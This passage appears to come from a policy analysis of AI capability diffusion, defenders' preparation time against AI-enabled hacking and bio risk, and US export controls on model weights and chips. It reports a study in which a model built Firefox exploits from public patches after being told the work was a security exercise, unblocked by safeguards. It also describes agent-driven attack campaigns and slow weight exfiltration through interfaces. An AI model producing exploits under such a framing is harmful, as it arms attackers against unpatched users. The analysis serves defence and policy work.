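The same reasoning applies when rivalry makes a leader release sooner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models an AI race in which a firm's internal capabilities earn money and become visible to others only after a deployment lag. Race pressure could shorten that lag. An earlier release gives defenders more warning if followers would reach the same level on a fixed date through their own work. But if followers mostly learn from the leader's published answers, they also catch up earlier,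 and defenders gain little or no extra warning.

Rivalry may also shorten the period in which a developer gives a model only to defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses the length of this period by weighing the benefit to defenders against the cost of postponing the general release. The paper doesn't study competition between developers, but delay costs a company more if it is losing customers to a rival every week, so a company with a clear lead can wait longer.

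The answer also depends on what "less competition" means. If only one company in the world could train advanced models, no other developer could publish a model that matched its own, so nearly all public spread would count as the result of competition. That comparison is of little use to a government that can't abolish every other developer. A more practical comparison keeps the same companies, chips and researchers but removes the advantage of releasing sooner, more openly or with less protection than a rival.

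In that case, followers would still benefit from cheaper training and some would still publish weights. They would have less reason to copy the leader, and some would wait longer before publishing. But leaders might share more of their methods. If this reduced the median time to a match to five months, the chance of containment at six months would fall from 55% in the original example to about 31%.

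For current hacking skills, zero to three months is a reasonable planning range for the time that competition takes from defenders. This range is a judgement, not a measurement. In the worked example, blocking all imitation added 2.3 months to the median, and competition causes only part of actual imitation. Pressure to publish weights may add to the loss, while secrecy reduces it. The loss could be larger for a skill that imitators can learn unusually well from the leader's answers. Competition could even give defenders more time if it mainly makes leaders hide their methods.

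### Evidence that would isolate competition

Release dates are the easiest evidence to get, but releases often fall close together by chance. In the newsletter *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) reports that flagship releases from seven major developers came an average of 38 days apart in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. If releases happened at random at those rates, the chance of at least one in any ten-day period would be about 23% in 2023 and about 51% in 2025. A company that launches a model within ten days of a rival may therefore not be reacting to it.

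A better test would compare companies' planned launch and testing dates with the actual ones. If companies regularly brought launches forward or shortened safety testing after a rival's announcement, that would be good evidence of race pressure. Outsiders seldom see the plans, but regulators or courts could ask for them. To learn about the spread of capabilities, investigators would also need to check whether such announcements changed companies' decisions to publish model weights.

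Public benchmark records can supply some of the dates. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive to track when eight developers improved their best scores on 24 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026. Its main analysis excludes some benchmarks because minor versions and resubmissions change their scores far more often than companies release flagship models. Anyone studying how developers react to rivals would need to exclude them too, to avoid mistaking routine updates for reactions.

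Another comparison is between periods with one clear leader and periods of closer competition. Open-weight developers took much longer to match GPT-4 than to follow o1-preview. But a model that is hard to reproduce creates both a clear leader and a long lag, so the difference doesn't show that weaker competition protected defenders. It would be more informative to check whether the same company tests for longer, gives defenders earlier access or protects its weights better when its lead is large. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos fits that pattern, but it is a single case, and the model's unusual hacking skill could explain the decision on its own.

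Changes in the lag after developers improve their defences against distillation could show how much time imitation saves. To attribute that time to competition, investigators would also need to know why followers copied. A company that distils a rival's model because it is the cheapest source of training data might do so even without a race. Comparing records of how much the company copied before and after a rival's launch with its budget for other data would help show whether it copied to compete or to save money.

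## Comparing the preparation time with the time defenders need

In the worked example, a hacking skill had a 50% chance of staying contained for 6.3 months and a 90% chance of staying contained for 3.6 months. To make a program safe in that time, people have to find its flaws, write fixes and get them installed. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than writing fixes or getting them installed.

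### How long the work takes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in open-source software. By 22 May it had collected 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 to be real. The projects' maintainers had fixed 97.

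Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. Someone has to read each report because the model often overstates how serious a flaw is. Of 27 flaws listed in the standard public catalogue, the model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now gets roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes, according to an Anthropic update quoted on longform.social.

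The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains that people who report a serious flaw customarily give the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Many vendors fix flaws sooner.

Organisations often take longer than they should to install fixes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in Verizon's data on 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully fix flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. These flaws are the most urgent to fix, but organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports a median of 87 days, as measured by the credit-rating company Moody's. The two companies use different data, so the higher figure doesn't show that organisations became slower during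 2026.

These medians give a rough idea of whether the work fits into the preparation time, if somebody reports the flaw on the first day:

| Time to write the fix | Median time to install it | Total | Within 3.6 months (110 days)? | Within 6.3 months (192 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43 days | 133 days | No | Yes |
| 90 days | 87 days | 177 days | No | Yes, barely |
| 7 days | 43 days | 50 days | Yes | Yes |
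| 7 days | 87 days | 94 days | Yes | Yes |

The median organisation could therefore just about finish in time, but half of organisations are slower. If competition shortens a 6.3-month window by three months, only the third row still fits comfortably.

The backlog looks worse than this in counts of open flaws, because they mostly pick up the flaws that nobody fixes. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms had been open for at least 90 days. If a firm finds 100 flaws a week, fixes 90 of them within a week and leaves the other ten open for two years, about 80% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old.

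### After the skill has spread

Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, defenders have to install every new fix quickly. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skilled people a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, cited by Anthropic, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

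In late August 2026, an attacker needed four days for a campaign against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents running on a cheap open-weight model. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

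In November, Google reported the first attackers it had seen automate the whole process, from comparing software versions to breaking in, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Few organisations can keep up. Even the best fix only 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detecting them, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, said in a May presentation that patching faster is now impossible at these volumes. He recommends measures such as dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder who gets into one can't easily reach the others. Organisations can do this before anyone finds the flaw, so it is a good use of preparation time.

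### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

Firefox's code is public, so a fix can be visible before users receive the update that contains it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an attacker with little skill could use this interval. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to produce an attack, using only the information available when each Firefox version came out.

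The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who visited the attacker's page with one of these versions could lose files or saved passwords without clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

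The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including preparing a realistic test environment and running early trials, which the $1,000 leaves out. A real attacker would have to do some of that work too. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues think a better model or better instructions might succeed.

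The study is strong evidence that developers should not publish a fix long before they ship it. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix on a Monday and ships it the following Monday. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to prepare then has five to six and a half days left before ordinary users can install the fix. If Mozilla publishes and ships on the same day, many users will have updated by the time the attacker is ready.

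Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release sooner, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but that may still be too slow. Keeping fixes private also means fewer outsiders can test them, and a faulty update can break a browser for millions of people.

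Secrecy also has to start early. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports that in October someone published corrected code for two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, before the official fix on the 21st. According to Ezra and Zhang, attacks reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the official fix. Attackers may not even need the corrected code to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one when he knew only roughly what it was about.

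Hiding the source code gives some protection, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to Mythos Preview. The model built working attacks for eight of them within 18 hours, whereas Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a managed fleet, SecurityWeek reports. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this.

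### Giving defenders the model first

Under staged access, a developer lets defenders use a model before everyone else, so they can finish some of their defensive work before attackers have a comparable model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early April.

Mozilla used the time well. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 30 a month over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Mozilla’s 20-year Firefox bug shows the risk of AI-accelerated zero-day discovery*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and its own better methods of directing them, so early access doesn't explain the whole increase. Mozilla also had engineers to write the fixes and experience from an earlier project with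 Anthropic, in which it had asked for all the suspected flaws in bulk instead of waiting for Anthropic to validate each one. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in one release.

Open-source projects as a whole did much less. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record at the start of November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Just 15 of those fixes dated from after the beginning of September, when GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, had just become available to download. By that record, defenders had therefore fixed about 200 of the findings in the four to five months between the two models.

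The comparison of 217 with 37,966 is too harsh, since many of the findings may be false or trivial, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Those fixes could be most of the benefit. Anthropic says its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but this figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and he called the low number of fixes "weird" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

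OpenAI limited access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in September, and it runs its own programmes for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Anthropic's programme is easier to judge because it has a public record.

Most organisations had no early access to Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic opened its programme to more applicants, including open-source maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. It reserves the least restricted access for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet each member of this group together, so a grid operator in a country the US government distrusts may have little chance of joining.

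A school that uses PaperCut couldn't have done much with Mythos anyway, because it can't rewrite PaperCut's software. It needs the vendor to fix the flaw and someone to install the update that week. Staged access can even hurt such a school if it leads to many published fixes that the school is slow to install, because each fix also helps attackers.

Governments and companies have started to pay for the slower parts of the work. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports and fixes, and industry announced at least five projects to help open-source maintainers around the same time. But by then, three of the four to five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 had passed. If these projects had existed in April, maintainers could have spent those three months fixing flaws.

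### Why the same months buy less in biology

Software defenders can look for a flaw, fix it and send the fix to millions of computers within days. Defence against a new virus depends on factories, clinical trials and deliveries. In the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but a year later a large part of the world's population still hadn't had a dose. The researchers also knew which virus they were fighting, which defenders preparing for a future attack don't. Even for flu, researchers have been seeking a universal vaccine for decades.

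Other defences don't depend on the particular virus. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and monitor outbreaks. These measures also take years to build, partly because they need money and political support. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for screening of DNA orders, but President Trump revoked it 15 months later.

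If such a programme takes five years, a six-month window covers a tenth of it. Reducing competition enough to add three months would raise that to 15%, which would hardly improve people's protection by the time the window closes. In biology, slowing the race is therefore a weak substitute for starting early. In software, the same three months could determine whether a typical organisation installs a fix in time.

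The preparation time in biology may be longer than test scores suggest, because a novice with a model still has to succeed in a laboratory. But it would have to be several times longer than the scores suggest to cover the whole programme.

### Adapting or containing

Some researchers think society should treat any delay mainly as time to adapt. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also prevents good uses.

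In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner argues that controls meant to keep a given AI skill away from terrorists would become steadily more intrusive and less effective, because they have to cover more people every year as the skill gets cheaper to reproduce. Rules aimed at the most advanced models only ever have to cover a few very expensive projects. She compares controls on a given skill to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

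Real nuclear controls have taken a lot of effort even without that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says they took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". She supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before equivalents become open, and wants better forecasts so that defenders can start preparing sooner. She disagrees with people who hope to contain a capability indefinitely.

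The main objection is that defenders can't adapt adequately to some harms. After an attack, a company can restore its files and fix the flaw, and other companies can learn from its mistake. A pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it, so a society that is 15% prepared may be barely better off than an unprepared one. Amodei raised the same worry about open-weight models. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage.

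The objection shows that failure would be terrible, but it doesn't make a model any easier to contain. It does justify giving up more for delay in biology than in hacking, for example by removing dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data. It also justifies controls on physical supplies. A person with a downloaded model still needs DNA and laboratory equipment, and sellers can refuse to supply them even after the model has spread everywhere.

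Work on biological defences would also have to begin based on a forecast, before any model clearly has the skill. Toner judged that it was already time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a research tool launched in February 2025, in which the company said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

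## What export controls on closed weights can and cannot hold back

A government that wants to give defenders more time can forbid companies to export certain goods or files. The United States tried this once for model weights, but withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. Its controls on AI chips have lasted longer and probably matter more for the spread of capabilities, because they limit the computing power followers can use to train their own models.

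### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items with possible military uses. Each entry has a code and a technical description, which might specify a chip's computing power. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad checks whether it needs a licence for that destination and, if so, applies to BIS. Depending on the country, BIS may presume approval, presume denial or presume neither. Some exceptions let companies export without applying.

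Emailing a controlled file to a customer abroad counts as an export, and so does showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it American goods.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

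The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The framework would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warned that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

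The rule created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). An Nvidia H100, a leading chip at the time, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. With 20,000 of them, a developer would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds,

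or almost five months. BIS didn't think any existing model met the criteria yet, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which AGORA holds as an unofficial copy, required a licence to export these weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from the listed countries could use an exception instead. They could also keep the weights in most other countries if the data centre met the rule's security standards, but not in China or anywhere else under a US arms embargo.

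The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A Chinese company with a large enough closed model could therefore have needed US permission to send it to a third country.

Open weights were exempt from the controls. US export law generally does not restrict published information, and BIS also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

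Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections was specific to model weights.

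### Which routes the rule could have blocked

The rule would have most affected what law-abiding companies did with their own weights. OpenAI would have needed a licence to send an Indian customer a model large enough to be covered, and BIS would probably have refused one. Fewer transfers to outsiders should mean fewer leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu, though both models were far too small for the rule to cover. Developers of the most capable closed models seldom share weights anyway, so the rule would mainly have limited where they could put data centres and set security standards for those abroad.

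Those standards required developers to keep weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff with access to the data centre, and have an outside assessor certify the centre's security every year. But an American developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no export licence, so it did not have to meet them.

The rule also addressed slow copying. An interface that normally sent out enough data for someone to extract the weights within six months could allow only a few specific actions, such as answering questions. For a 1-terabyte model, that limit is about 5.5 gigabytes a day. A thief who needed only a tenth of the file could get it through an interface just under the limit in less than three weeks, unless the company noticed or had set a lower limit.

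Stealing weights was already a crime, so the rule would mostly have given prosecutors another charge. That might deter an employee living in the United States, but it would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. The rule also let American companies' permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights without a licence, so it would not have kept an insider like Linwei Ding away from them.

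Even a rule that stopped all theft and leaks would do little to delay public access. In the earlier worked example, stopping them raised the chance that a capability was still contained after six months from 55% to 58%. Such a rule would do more to keep a model from one determined state, but a state is also the thief least likely to be deterred by American law.

**Imitation.** The rule did not stop developers from offering their models to foreign customers through an online service. A company that trained its own model on Claude's answers would not have broken the rule, which restricted the export of a model's weights but not its answers.

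Under the controls, any developer, American or foreign, could still have published its own model, so Z.ai could have released GLM-5.3 exactly as it did. If open weights had not been exempt and Z.ai had trained the model on American chips, the United States might have claimed authority over it, but could only have punished the company after the release. The Chinese government could stop such a release beforehand.

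An earlier attempt to control software shows how little punishment helps once copies have spread. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program. Copies soon reached other countries, although US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996, when people around the world had already been using PGP for years.

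### What happens when open-weight models catch up

The rule's threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. The rule exempted a closed model if training it took fewer operations than training a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. This exemption had no effect when the rule came out. The training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was one of the largest for an open-weight model and had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

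The effect would have appeared later. OpenAI has not published the number of operations it used to train GPT-5, but suppose it was 1.5 × 10^26 and the rule had stayed in force:

| Date | Event | GPT-5's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Companies must start to comply | Not yet released |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which scores 150.00 on Epoch AI's general index | Controlled |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60 | No longer controlled, if BIS relies on a similar index |

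The control would have lasted just over eight months after GPT-5's release. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6, so it could have stayed controlled until a better open-weight model appeared.

It makes sense to lift the restriction once anyone can download an equally good model, because restricting the closed one then achieves little. But this also means the rule could not have made open-weight models take longer to catch up. At most, it could have kept a leak or transfer from ending the preparation time early.

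General benchmarks are also a poor basis for deciding when to lift a control meant to prevent misuse. If an open-weight model matched a closed one overall but not at a dangerous skill, a rule based on those benchmarks would lift the control on the closed model's weights too soon. Such a rule could also keep a control in place after it had stopped being much use. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, and after that a control on Mythos Preview's weights would have done little to contain that skill, even if Mythos Preview was still the better model overall.

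Another problem with counting operations is that some developers need far fewer than others. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model without reaching 10^26 operations. BIS would have had to keep revising the threshold and to decide whether the number of operations "needed" to match an open-weight model meant an efficient developer's number or a typical one.

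### The position at the end of 2026

BIS formally repealed the Framework on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed both 4E091 and the rule on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule restricts chips and rented computing power but adds no new control on weights.

In June 2026 the government also restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The restriction may have rested on export law, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. 4E091 can hardly have been the basis, since BIS was not enforcing that control and it did not cover the use of a model through a service, but BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a specific item. Whatever its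 legal basis, such a restriction goes further than the Framework because it affects foreigners who only want to put questions to the model. It can therefore hinder distillation as well, though copiers may get round it through someone with an American account.

The US government has also threatened to punish companies for distillation. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. In November, when Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation, the department referred to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent, according to The Straits Times.

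Adding Chinese companies to the Entity List would have little further effect on those that already can't legally buy the best American chips. Financial sanctions could hurt these companies more, because such sanctions generally forbid Americans to do business with the target, and Moonshot earns money from American companies that deploy its models. But sanctions can't remove what a model has already learned, and a company that has lost its foreign customers can still publish its weights.

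### From selling chips to renting them out

After the chip controls of October 2022, many Chinese companies rented computing power in other countries instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

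Policy on chip sales has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming denial (*BIS's Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities (2026)*). The November rule then tightened controls on rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

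The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

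The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 750 such chips, that would take

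2,800,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model like V3 without the data centre needing a licence, though the largest open-weight models of 2026 probably need much more. Short training runs on a rival's answers, like the one in *s1*, would fit easily within the limit.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority over rented computing power, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved.

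The controls' effect also depends heavily on enforcement by the Commerce Department. The department had resisted the new restrictions while other senior officials pushed for them, according to Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*, and in its announcement the department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

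### Evidence that chip limits slow followers

Unlike a control on weights, a limit on chips can slow followers' efforts to build a matching model. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

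Suppose a developer loses a quarter of its computing power and can't replace it. A training run that used to take three months would then take four. Alternatively, the developer could wait until training became cheap enough to do the same work with what it has left. If the cost halves every 6 to 8.5 months, as in the earlier examples, the wait would be

log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) × 6 to 8.5 months ≈ 2.5 to 3.5 months.

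That is about the upper end of the zero to three months that defenders may lose to competition. A developer that rents most of its chips would lose more time, while one with its own data centres might lose none. Either could reduce the delay by buying smuggled or Chinese chips, or by using less of its computing power to serve customers.

The rule shows early signs of having an effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Data centres in Asia also now have spare capacity, which is good evidence that some customers have lost access. The article's estimate that the lag could grow to nine months is weaker evidence that chip limits work, because it also assumes that defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. Models released in November had finished most or all of their training before the rule took effect, so they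 aren't evidence of how well it works.

The earlier lags don't show what strict chip limits would do either, since enforcement seems to have been poor. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. If he is right, those companies stayed within months of the leaders partly by using chips the controls were meant to deny them. Better enforcement could then slow them more than the earlier lags suggest.

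Chinese chips can replace only part of the loss for now. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT a peak speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models. These are manufacturers' figures. Real performance also depends on software and on how well thousands of chips work together, but a company would still need many more Huawei chips to do the same work. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, so the restrictions may become less effective as Chinese hardware improves.

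### Pressure to copy and to publish

The main objection to chip limits is that they encourage capabilities to spread by other routes. A developer short of computing power has more reason to train on a rival model's answers, and The Straits Times notes that this practice, called distillation, could undercut the restrictions. It is unclear how much chip limits increase this copying, because much of it would probably happen without them. Distillation also can't fully make up for a chip shortage, since a copier still needs computing power for its base model and reinforcement learning.

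Chip limits can also encourage open release, since a company short of chips can let customers run the model themselves. The limits would then delay a model that matches the closed ones, but make it more likely that anyone could download it. Nearly all leading Chinese developers already publish their weights, so few are left for the limits to influence. Alibaba has moved the other way, offering its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service despite the chip restrictions.

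Developers outside China can also limit how much time the restrictions gain. Suppose a Chinese company would publish a model with a dangerous hacking skill after six months, and a French or American company would publish a comparable one after eight. A chip rule that delays the Chinese company by three months delays public access by only two, because the other company can still get all the chips it can afford. Once either model is published, a criminal group needs only a few rented chips to run it, far fewer than the 750 at which the November rule begins to apply.
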